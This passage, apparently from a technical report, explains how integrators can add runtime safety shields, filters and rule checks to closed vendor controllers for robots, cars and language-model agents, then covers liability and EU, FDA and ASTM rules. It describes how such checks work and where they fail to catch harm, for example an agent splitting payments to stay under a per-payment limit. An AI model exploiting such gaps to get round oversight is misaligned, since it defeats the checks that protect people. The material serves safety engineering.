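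Without the model, a shield cannot offer a guarantee either, and neither can a simpler controller. The integrator can then only restrict the machine to conditions where it has been shown to work, or choose another product. If the policy lacks a skill the job requires, a shield may keep the machine safe but leave it stuck, for example in front of a wall, and the integrator needs a planner or a different policy.

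In most cases, access to the weights would not remove the need for a shield. Corsi and colleagues had full access to hundreds of networks and still needed one.

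## Fitting a shield to a vendor's controller

A product can be easy to shield even if the vendor keeps its weights closed. Whether an integrator can add a shield depends mainly on the product's interface, meaning the signals that enter and leave it and the rules for using them.

### What the integrator has to obtain

An integrator should settle six things with the vendor before buying:

- The command before it reaches the actuators. A copy that arrives afterwards is enough for a log, but not for a shield.
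- A reading of the state from outside the product. If the shield relies on the controller's own measurements, one fault can mislead both. In *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026), researchers gave a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, an extra camera, motion sensor, computer and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Their safety filter treated every lidar point within 3.5 metres as something to avoid.
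- The units, meaning and timing of each signal. Suppose the vehicle from the barrier-function example reports its speed in metres per second and the shield reads the number as kilometres per hour. At 10 metres per second, the shield would then reserve 0.8 metres for stopping instead of 10.
- Permission to override. The actuators must accept the shield's commands in place of the product's, and the contract must allow this.
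- A defined response to overrides. A product might treat a motor that ignores its commands as broken and shut down. Ideally, it has an input that reports the command the actuators actually received, which would also prevent the speed overshoot of the warehouse robot described earlier.
- Notice of updates, including any change to the interface.

Boston Dynamics makes some of this available for Spot. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), researchers controlled the robot with their own neural network. They read state estimates from the company's programming interface and sent back target positions for the joints, along with a stiffness and a damping value. The motor torques depend on all three. At the stiffness they used, 60 newton-metres per radian, a target 0.1 radians from a joint's current angle calls for 6 newton-metres of torque before damping. Doubling the stiffness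 raises this to 12, so a shield has to check the stiffness as well as the target.

This interface lets an integrator replace the vendor's walking controller. To shield that controller, the integrator would also have to intercept its joint commands and hold them until the shield had checked them. The state estimates also come from the vendor's software, so they are not an independent reading.

### When the product drives its own actuators

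An integrator cannot fit a post-shield to a sealed product that contains both the controller and the motor drives. Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall is such a product, and the hasty policy controls it. At a gap of 4 and a speed of 2, the policy commands +1. The integrator can first detect this from the next measurement, a gap of 1 at speed 3, when it is too late to prevent the crash.

The integrator can still protect the vehicle by adding a separate brake that is stronger than the product's motor. Because the shield cannot see the command, it has to assume the worst one. It engages the brake whenever accelerating would take the vehicle out of the invariant set:

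| Speed | Smallest gap in the invariant set | Smallest gap at which the brake can stay off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |

The guarantee is the same as before, but the shield is less permissive. It stops the hasty policy at the same steps as the ordinary shield. The ordinary shield never overrode the cautious policy, but this one brakes at a gap of 2 and a speed of 1, although the policy's command there was safe. If the policy then speeds up again, it reaches its final position one step late.

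A separate brake does not suit every machine. Cutting power to a drone's motors, for example, makes the drone fall. The brake must also override whatever the product is doing, and a fatal crash in 2018 involved two products that had no rule for which should override the other.

### Two braking systems in one car

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but it switched off whenever Uber's proprietary system was in control. Both companies gave the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, the same two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other. The car's brake module also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent braking commands.

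Uber's system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was concerned about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors. The impact speeds in those three cases are also hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits, because the car was still travelling at more than 43 miles per hour when the simulated braking began and the system could reduce its speed by at most 30 miles per hour.

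Even so, the case shows that an integrator loses a backup by switching off a protective system instead of connecting it properly. In draft testimony to a US Senate committee, the NTSB concluded that Uber had "removed a layer of safety redundancy" without fully replacing it. Volvo's system was closer to the separate brake above, built by a different company from the controller. It was not a shield in the strict sense, because it did not check Uber's commands against an invariant set.

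When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, both systems stayed on. Uber had moved its radars to other frequencies, and the companies had agreed which system would take priority when both commanded emergency braking, which the NTSB says depends on the circumstances. A shield with a proof needs a stricter arrangement, in which its override always takes priority.

### Filtering the instructions that enter a product

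Some sealed products accept instructions from outside. A walking robot, for example, may take a desired velocity and compute the leg movements itself. The integrator can then place the shield in front of the product, so that the shield checks the instructions instead of the motor commands.

The robotic guide dog in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) has a filter of this kind. As the robot approaches an obstacle, the filter gradually reduces its forward velocity to zero at a critical distance. The filter also blocks sideways movement towards nearby obstacles and moves the robot away if it is too close.

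Some interfaces do not allow this. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) replaced the built-in locomotion interface of a Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, with a walking controller trained by the research team, so that a safety filter could override the robot in real time. A buyer who wants to keep the vendor's walking controller cannot do the same.

Placing the shield in front of the product changes what the guarantee depends on. The product now stands between the shield and the motors, so it becomes part of the environment, and the environment model has to describe how well it follows instructions. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, built such a model for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They describe the robot's position $x_k$ at step $k$ by

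$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k) + G(x_k)\,u_k + d_k$$

where $u_k$ is the velocity instruction, $F$ and $G$ describe a robot that obeys perfectly, and $d_k$ is the error that the real robot and its walking controller add. They recorded the robot walking without obstacles and trained a neural network to predict the distribution of $d_k$. This takes only stream access to the walking controller, which they treated as unknown, although they had trained it themselves.

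The shield picks the instruction closest to the desired one that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[h(x_{k+1})] \ge \alpha\, h(x_k)$$

where $h$ is a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle beyond a required minimum, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The margin may shrink, but on average by no more than a fixed proportion at each step. The probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps is then at most

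$$e^{\alpha^K h(x_0)/\delta}\left(\frac{\sigma^2 K}{\lambda}\right)^{\lambda/\delta^2}, \qquad \lambda = \alpha^K h(x_0)\,\delta + \sigma^2 K$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a limit on the variance of the next margin and $\delta$ is a limit on how far the margin can fall below its expected value in one step. Yang and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ from the recorded data, so the bound is only as reliable as the recording.

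If the robot starts with a margin of 2 metres, and $\alpha = 0.9$, $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the bound is about 7%. If a vendor update made the gait less regular and doubled $\sigma$ to 0.1, the bound would rise to 27%, even though the shield's code and the robot's interface had not changed. A certified shield placed after the controller does not have this problem.

If nobody has usable equations for the product and machine together, the integrator can learn the filter by trial and error in a simulator that contains both. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) presents a method for systems whose dynamics are available only as a black box. It uses simulated disturbances to train a value function that estimates how safely the system can continue from each state. An exact value function would serve as a barrier function, but errors in the learned approximation weaken the guarantee.

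### Products on a bench, on a network or under seal

The choice of synthesis method depends on how the integrator can reach the product:

| Product | What the integrator can do | Suitable shields |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded controller on a test bench | Query it quickly in simulated states | Certified sets; fallbacks fitted to the policy, as in VRL; tuned thresholds, as in Aegis |
| Policy hosted by the vendor | Query it slowly and intercept every answer | Certified sets; fallbacks fitted to a log; thresholds tuned with few runs |
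| Sealed device | Only watch it | Separate brakes or filtered instructions, based on an environment model |

On a test bench, the integrator connects the controller's inputs to a simulator and records the controller's commands. If the controller has memory, the integrator also needs a way to reset it. Otherwise, its command in one state depends on the states in earlier queries.

Query speed matters most for tuning. The test runs by Shi and colleagues took 5 million commands per policy. A bench controller that answers 1,000 queries a second would supply them in 83 minutes. A hosted policy limited to 10 answers a second would need almost six days, and testing 20 thresholds at this scale would take nearly four months. A certified shield needs no queries, so rate limits don't affect it.

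A hosted policy also suits only processes that can wait for the network, such as cooling a data centre. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Google used in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, a cloud-based program received readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The program sent the best permitted actions to the data centre, where a local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

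If the AI system violated a constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch back from AI control to conventional rules at any time. The designers prioritised safety by restricting the system to a narrower operating range than they could have, which reduced the energy savings. Gamble and Gao still report average savings of about 30%.

The arrangement would suit a vendor's closed policy because the local check needs only the proposed actions. But Google was both vendor and customer, so the case doesn't show how an outside vendor would cooperate. Gamble and Gao also say that the local check compares actions with constraints, but they don't mention it predicting later states. A check that doesn't predict them might approve a series of settings that are each permitted but together let the temperature rise too far.

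### Safety layers for robot models

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training one takes a lot of data and computing power, so researchers have begun to add safety layers to finished models.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a layer called AEGIS, which is unrelated to the method by Shi and colleagues. Like the shield by Huang and colleagues, AEGIS uses a barrier function to keep an ellipsoid around the robot's hand away from one around the obstacle. To choose the obstacle, a separate vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the object most likely to be in the way.

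In the environment model, which is very simple, the hand's velocity is proportional to the command. The layer needs the controller's final command and its own view of the scene, but not the controller's weights, so it could also work with a hosted model. The barrier-function step took about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle.

Hu and colleagues tested the layer on π0.5, one of the two policies that Huang and colleagues shielded, in 1,600 simulated attempts at tasks with obstacles. The table gives the results when the arm could both move and rotate its hand.

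| | Attempts without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with the safety layer | 68.9% | 67.5% |

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand never hits the obstacle if the layer has identified, located and enclosed it correctly. Yet 31% of the attempts with the layer still involved a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these to perception errors, in which the layer picked the wrong object, misjudged its position or made the ellipsoid around it too small. In other cases, an unprotected part of the arm may have hit something. *VLPSA* (2026) addresses this last problem with a safety layer for the robot's whole body.

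The completion rate rose on average because collisions often spoil a task, for example by knocking an object in front of the target. But it fell from 54.3% to 46.3% on the longest tasks. Hu and colleagues also saw overrides leave the arm in unfamiliar positions, such as unusually high ones, from which the policy failed to recover.

Other safety methods for these models need access to more than the final command. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies safety constraints while the model is generating its movements, which an integrator cannot do from outside the model. The constraints also cover a whole sequence of planned movements, while most filters check only the next one. An integrator could get part of this benefit if the vendor's interface returned the full sequence, because a shield could then check several steps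 ahead.

### Rule checks without an environment model

Some safety layers compare commands with fixed limits and make no predictions. They are easy to add to a closed product but do not give the guarantee described earlier.

*Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) describes an independent guard between the controller and the motors of a Unitree Go2. The guard limits a joint's target to within 1.3 radians of its measured angle and 0.7 radians of the previous target. These limits were chosen to leave a margin above values from a simulation, and the paper calls them "not formal safety bounds". The controller ran 250 times a second. If it updated the target at every step, the second limit would let the target move by up to 175 radians, or about 28 full turns, per second. The guard can therefore catch an extreme command, but it cannot keep the robot from falling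 over or walking into someone.

comma.ai's driver-assistance system, openpilot, combines such limits with a human fallback. Its software steers an ordinary car and controls its speed. A separate device, the panda, connects the software to the car and filters its messages. Pressing the brake pedal immediately cancels openpilot's permission to send control messages. The panda also restricts these messages so that the car cannot change course too quickly for the driver to react. According to comma.ai's documentation page *Safety*, the car takes 0.9 seconds of maximum steering under these limits to move one metre sideways.

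Because of this separation, comma.ai writes in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". The claim is sound for the limits the panda enforces, but those limits would not stop openpilot from steering slowly into another car. The driver has to prevent that, and the company's safety model requires the driver to pay attention at all times. The company also assumes that the software can always safely do nothing, which is true only while someone is ready to take over.

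Language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks such as making payments, raise the same problem in software. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language for writing rules that apply while an agent runs. Each rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, when the agent tries to make a payment, a rule can check whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if so, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also make the agent re-examine its action, but this is a weaker protection because it relies on the same model that may have made the mistake.

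Such rules need only the agent's proposed actions, so they can work with a hosted model if the integrator's software carries them out. If every payment passes through the check, the rule guarantees that no payment above the limit goes out without confirmation. Like the traffic-light shield, the rule needs no environment model to guarantee this.

The guarantee does not cover the consequences of those actions. With a limit of $1,000, an agent could make ten payments of $900 without asking anyone. A rule that limits the day's total payments would prevent this. A rule against overdrawing the account is harder to enforce because other people can also withdraw money, so the shield would need a model of how much they might take out. The certificates for tool-using agents described earlier use such a model, estimated from data.

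### What a vendor update changes

When a vendor replaces a policy, the effect on the shield depends on the shield's design and position:

| Shield | After a policy update | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, between the controller and the actuators | The guarantee remains valid, but the override rate may change | Override counts |
| Tuned to the old policy | The test results no longer apply | Simulated runs and tuning |
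| In front of the product | The model of the product may be wrong | Recordings of how it follows instructions |
| Rule check on commands | The limits still apply | Override counts |

The first row assumes that the machine and the interface stay the same, but an update might change them unnoticed. For example, if new software doubled the stiffness that Spot's motors apply and the shield did not check stiffness, the same target angles would produce larger torques than the shield's environment model predicts.

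The following procedure covers the main risks:

1. Compare the old and new interfaces, including units, timing and the response to overrides. If anything has changed, revise the shield before going on.
2. With query access, feed the new policy the states recorded under the old one, and count how many of its commands the shield would override. This is quick, but it covers only states that the old policy reached.
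3. Run the new policy and the shield together in simulation. For a tuned shield, repeat the tuning and reject any threshold that allows a violation.
4. If the shield stands in front of the product, record the product following instructions in a space without obstacles, and fit the error model again.
5. Operate the machine under restricted conditions, such as low speed, and compare the override rate with the old one. Keep the old version available in case the new one does worse.

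In the last step, the integrator should count a series of consecutive overrides as one event, because one bad decision can cause many overrides in a row. If these events are independent, a rise from 100 one week to 130 the next is about the largest that chance alone would be likely to produce.

comma.ai's rules for modified versions of openpilot reflect the same distinction between policy and shield. The company invites users to change the neural network but tells them to leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. According to *Safety*, anyone who does change the safety code must keep the full set of safety tests, pass all of them and add tests for the changes. The company also tests openpilot in simulation, on hardware and in vehicles before each release, so its own updates still go through testing even though the safety checks do not depend on the network.

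### The vendor's interests

Vendors that keep their weights private still have reason to limit access to the controller, because a competitor with enough of its inputs and outputs can train a copy. This can work well on a simple task, as the decision tree fitted to the taxi network showed. The data for that tree came from ordinary operation, so limiting queries would not have prevented the copying. It is much less clear how many examples a competitor would need to copy a large robot model.

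A certified shield is the easiest kind for a vendor to accept, because building it requires no queries. For a tuned shield, the integrator could send the shield and the simulator to the vendor, who would run them with the policy and return only the violation and override counts. The integrator would have to trust those counts, unless both sides used an independent laboratory.

A customer whose robot arm fails on long tasks may blame the vendor's policy when the cause may be a safety layer that pushed the arm into unfamiliar positions, as in the tests by Hu and colleagues. A log of every proposed command, the command sent and the state at the time would help settle such disputes. If failures mostly follow overrides of safe commands, the integrator should improve the shield, but if the overridden commands were unsafe, the vendor has a fault to correct.

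The vendor could use the same override log to improve the policy. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a safety filter to calculate corrections while the robot runs, without applying them. It then uses the corrections to update the model, which afterwards runs without the filter. An integrator without the weights cannot do this, but could offer the vendor its log in exchange for better access to the interface. The integrator should keep the shield even after such an update.

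## Responsibility when the shield and the controller have different makers

A shield's guarantee can hold for any policy without settling who is responsible for an accident. When a vendor supplies the controller and an integrator adds the shield, each can blame the other's component, and neither has all the evidence.

### A hypothetical accident

A warehouse robot runs on a vendor's closed controller behind an integrator's shield. It drives towards a worker at 3 metres per second. The shield's environment model assumes that the brakes can slow the robot by 5 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 0.9 metres. But the brakes have worn and now slow the robot at only half that rate, so the true stopping distance is 1.8 metres. The controller keeps commanding full speed, and the shield passes its commands until the robot is 0.9 metres from the worker. The shield then brakes,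 but the robot hits the worker at about 2.1 metres per second.

In this case, the controller issued unsafe commands and the shield missed them. If a shield controls the only path to the actuators and its assumptions hold, no command can cause harm that its safety specification rules out. When such harm occurs, one of the assumptions has failed, and the integrator made most of them. The vendor also has to explain the controller's behavior if it promised that the controller would slow down for people.

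Responsibility shifts in two variations of this case. In one, the controller raises the robot's forks into a shelf and a box falls on the worker. The shield had no rule to apply because the safety specification covered only collisions with people. In the other, the controller's command is safe, but the shield mistakes a reflection for a person and overrides the command by braking hard, which makes the load slide off and injure someone.

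| Cause of the injury | What the vendor should be able to show | What the integrator should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe command outside the specification (forks) | What its documents said about fork movements | Why the specification left them out |
| Unsafe command that the shield missed (brakes) | How the controller was meant to behave near people | Where the braking figure came from, and when anyone last tested the brakes |
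| Needless override (reflection) | That its command was safe and that the controller tolerates overrides | That the sensors and the rate of false alarms met the design |

The table lists questions an engineer would ask, and a court may ask different ones. Investigators could answer some of the engineer's questions from a log of commands. To learn why the controller did not slow down, they would also have to feed the recorded states to the same version of the policy, starting from the same memory contents. If the vendor has replaced that version and kept no copy, nobody can run this test.

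### What an aviation standard asks of each component

Aviation authorities traditionally expect developers to show that they built each piece of software under strict procedures, a requirement that closed commercial products usually cannot meet. The standards body ASTM describes an alternative for drones, called run-time assurance, in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an edition it lists as active. The architecture is similar to a shield. A safety component monitors the untrusted function or the aircraft, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when a limit is near. Another component checks the incoming data.

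These trusted components must reach the level of assurance required by a safety assessment, but the untrusted function need not. It can be a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, and the standard is intended to let the product's maker upgrade it after certification with few changes to the approval.

The standard also limits where the aircraft may rely on this protection. If $D_{RF}$ is the set of conditions in which some recovery function is proven to work, and $D_M$ the set in which some monitor is proven to detect trouble, the covered conditions are

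$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_M$$

If the recovery function works in winds of up to 10 metres per second and the monitor's camera works only in daylight, the drone may rely on the system only when both conditions are met.

ASTM distinguishes between "shall", which marks a requirement, and "should", which marks a recommendation. Nearly all the requirements concern the trusted components. The designer must measure delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands, and detect failures in the protective components themselves. Most of what the standard asks about the controller is only recommended:

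- The designer should assess what hazard a failure of the controller would create. The answer determines how much assurance the monitor and the fallback need.
- The designer should test the controller enough to show that it performs as intended.
- The designer should not use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.
- The specification should state an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the system should not switch back and forth frequently.

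An integrator could collect this evidence with query access. But in the standard, the "designer" is whoever designs or integrates the whole system, including the untrusted function, so the integrator has the burden of proof for a component it did not build.

Following the standard does not ensure approval. ASTM noted in 2021 that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues discuss the reasoning behind the revision in *ASTM F3269*. One of them worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, but that does not make the standard the agency's policy.

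### Insulin controllers, pumps and sensors from different makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has rules for insulin delivery systems that patients can assemble from several companies' parts. A glucose sensor measures blood sugar, a controller calculates the dose, and a pump delivers the insulin. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out what the controller's maker must provide.

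The controller's maker must specify the performance required of connected sensors and pumps, and the controller may normally work only with types that the FDA has cleared for this use. The maker must also have a procedure for sharing its interface specification with the makers of those devices, and a plan, agreed in advance, that assigns complaints, incident reports and investigations among the companies.

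The FDA lists failure to find the root cause of a malfunction as one of the risks. To address this, it calls for a log of the commands the controller issued, the confirmations it received, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. The log must be accessible long enough for an audit and help the companies share information with each other.

The FDA divides the work differently from ASTM. The controller's maker must give the FDA clinical data on the controller and show that it works safely with the other products in the system, even if there is a safeguard elsewhere in the system. The rule does not require the maker to disclose the controller's internal workings to the pump company.

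The same regulation covers devices that resemble a shield. FDA's *Product Classification* describes an "insulin suspend" controller, which only stops and restarts a pump's insulin according to glucose readings and set thresholds. FDA cleared a software-only product from Medtronic under this regulation in its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026). A patient who goes without insulin for too long can become dangerously ill, so a needless override could injure someone, as the sudden braking did in the warehouse.

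### Compensation under the EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The rules apply to products placed on the market after that date.

The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the machine or in the vendor's cloud, and treats a developer of AI systems as a manufacturer. The integrator that sells the finished robot is also a manufacturer. The controller's vendor can be liable as well, because liability extends to the maker of a component whose defect made the whole product defective.

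The injured worker has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that several companies can be jointly and severally liable. She can then claim the full amount from either company without first settling the dispute between them, and the one that pays has to recover a share from the other.

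The Directive compensates only people, and it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. If the robot had crushed a pallet of the warehouse's goods, the owner would have had to rely on its contracts or other national law.

The legal position changes if someone adds a shield to a complete robot after the vendor has sold it. A party that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes a manufacturer, but it can escape liability if the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. How this applies to shields is unclear, because a shield leaves the weights untouched but changes what the machine does. It is meant to reduce risk but can create a new hazard, such as sudden braking. A party that added a shield would probably have a good defence in the forks case and a poor one in the reflection case.

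The vendor's liability depends largely on what it controls. Under the preamble to the Directive, a manufacturer does not consent to a connected component merely by making the connection technically possible or by not prohibiting it, so publishing an interface for shields should not by itself make the vendor liable for them. But *Liability for defective products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, says that courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with the one at issue. A vendor that knows its customers use shields would find it hard to defend a controller that speeds up dangerously after an override. A vendor that can still send updates keeps the product within its control, so it cannot escape liability for a defect by showing that an update introduced it after the sale.

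### The AI Act's rules for suppliers and modifiers

The EU's AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the "provider", usually the company that sells the system under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which covers supply chains, another company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently.

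*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened the vendor's duties. When another company takes over as provider, the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The supplier of a component for a high-risk system must also sign a written agreement with the system's provider about information, technical access and other help. Authorities can fine companies that breach either duty.

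None of this expressly entitles an integrator to the weights. "Targeted technical access" for testing sounds more like query access, and the Act protects trade secrets. The vendor also has no duty to help a new provider if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so an integrator has reason to look for such a sentence before buying.

A shield does not replace the missing information, because the Act also regulates how developers make a high-risk system. For example, the data used to train the policy must meet quality criteria. An integrator that becomes the provider could prove that its shield prevents every collision and still need the vendor's help to show that the training data meets those criteria.

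Article 25 and the other main duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in the supply of water and electricity. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The liability rules start almost a year before the first of these dates, so an integrator may have to compensate an injured person before it has any right under Article 25 to the vendor's cooperation.

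Article 25 may never apply directly to the warehouse robot. The Omnibus moved machinery into the group of products, which already included aircraft and cars, that the AI Act mostly leaves to separate legislation. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus lists the AI Act articles that these requirements must reflect, and Article 25 is not among them. Unless the Commission goes beyond the list, an integrator of industrial robots will have to obtain cooperation by contract. For aviation, the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components.

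It is also unclear how shields themselves should be classified. The new definition of a safety component covers anything intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which fits a shield well. But the high-risk rules apply only to AI systems, and a shield that is just a fixed table of permitted commands may not be one. A vendor might also argue that its controller is no longer a safety component once a shield prevents its failures from hurting anyone. The Omnibus includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, but does not specify whether to assume that other safeguards work.

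Older systems stay outside the EU AI Act's rules unless their design changes significantly after the start date. If a regulator counted a new shield as a significant change, the law would discourage owners from adding one. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on modifications and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

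### What the contract should settle

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. A contract can deal with the particular product, and the accident above suggests what it should contain:

- Interface documents. The contract should make the vendor's description of the interface binding, so that the vendor answers for an error in it. The earlier list of what an integrator needs from the interface could serve as an annex.
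- Updates. The integrator needs advance notice, time to test and the right to stay on the old version meanwhile. The vendor should archive every version it releases. Claims under the EU's liability rules can generally arise for ten years after a product reaches the market, which is a sensible minimum for the archive.
- Queries. The contract should state how many test queries the integrator may make and how fast. It should separately guarantee a replay after an accident, if necessary at an independent laboratory.
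- Logs. The log of commands described earlier should also record the time and the software versions. At 20 entries a second and 100 bytes each, a year of continuous operation takes about 63 gigabytes, so storage is not an obstacle unless the log includes camera images. The vendor will want the contract to forbid using the log to copy the policy.
- Warranty. A vendor could treat the shield as an unauthorised modification and withdraw its warranty. A fairer term would keep the warranty for commands that the shield passed unchanged and make the integrator responsible for replacements.

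The vendor could also promise a maximum rate of unsafe commands, and the shield would measure the actual rate in daily use. The two companies would have to agree on the environment model that defines "unsafe". Otherwise, an overcautious shield would make the vendor appear to have broken its promise even when the controller is good.

Such terms only divide the cost between the companies, because a contract cannot take away an injured person's rights under the Directive. Integrators should be especially careful with small software suppliers, whose contracts may restrict the integrator's right to recover compensation from them.

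### Whether a shield moves responsibility to the wrong party

Supporters of shields can argue that a buyer can be protected from a controller's failures without knowing why they happen. ASTM gives an example in which the untrusted function is a human pilot. On some US Air Force F-16s, an automatic system takes over only when a crash into the ground is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back to the pilot. It works without an explanation of the pilot's mistake. A shield similarly protects the buyer of a closed controller, who does not have to wait for the vendor to admit or repair a fault.

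The opposing argument is that the shield makes the integrator responsible for faults it cannot investigate. An air force can question a pilot and order more training, but an integrator can do neither with a closed policy. The vendor could find the cause, but has less reason to look for it if the shield hides most of the failures and the integrator is responsible for the rest. The earlier case for giving auditors access to the weights supports this side, as does the FDA's concern with root causes.

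The first argument is convincing for harm that the safety specification covers. A brake test could reveal the worn brakes without access to the weights, and the integrator was better placed than the vendor to arrange one. It is reasonable to hold the integrator responsible for its own model, sensors and fallback. Even with the shield, though, the integrator still needed the vendor's cooperation to provide the interface and news of updates.

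The second argument is stronger when the harm lies outside the specification. After the accident with the forks, the integrator can add a rule about shelves, but without the vendor's help it has limited means of finding out what else the controller does badly. A vendor that refuses any investigation should therefore bear more of the cost of such accidents. The EU's liability rules let the injured worker claim from the vendor directly, but the vendor's final share of the cost may depend on what the integrator negotiated before the sale.
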